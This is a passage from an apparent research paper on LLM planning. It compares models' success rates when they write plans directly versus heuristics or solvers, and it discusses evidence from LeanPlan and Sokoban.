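| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 could write code that captured something useful about a domain, but it almost never carried out a long plan itself. The code helped because a computer did the part that GPT-4.1 could not. Astra's self-written solvers for ARC-AGI-3 games worked the same way.

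For the reasoning models, writing heuristics no longer solves many more problems than writing plans directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a larger share of tasks by writing plans than by writing heuristics, although its heuristics had only five minutes per task. With the repair loop, its heuristics solved 69%, about the same as its direct plans. Code still costs less, and a search never returns an invalid plan.

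Writing a solver arguably overcomes the weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out what every solution in an unfamiliar domain must contain, and its proofs hold for tasks of any size that meet their assumptions. Few direct answers show such a general understanding of a problem. The counterargument is that the same model, given one large task and no tools, would still have to track every state in text, and LeanPlan does not test whether it can.

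Sokoban is the best evidence against treating code as a general remedy. The model struggles there with more than carrying out a known method, so having a computer run the method removes only part of the problem. GPT-5 solved a third of the levels whether it wrote plans or a heuristic, and the repair loop, with a newer model, did no better. The more encouraging Sokoban results come from networks trained extensively on similar levels, such as OCLGen's results on problems that LAMA had failed to solve. Nobody has yet shown that this training carries over to the competition's largest levels.
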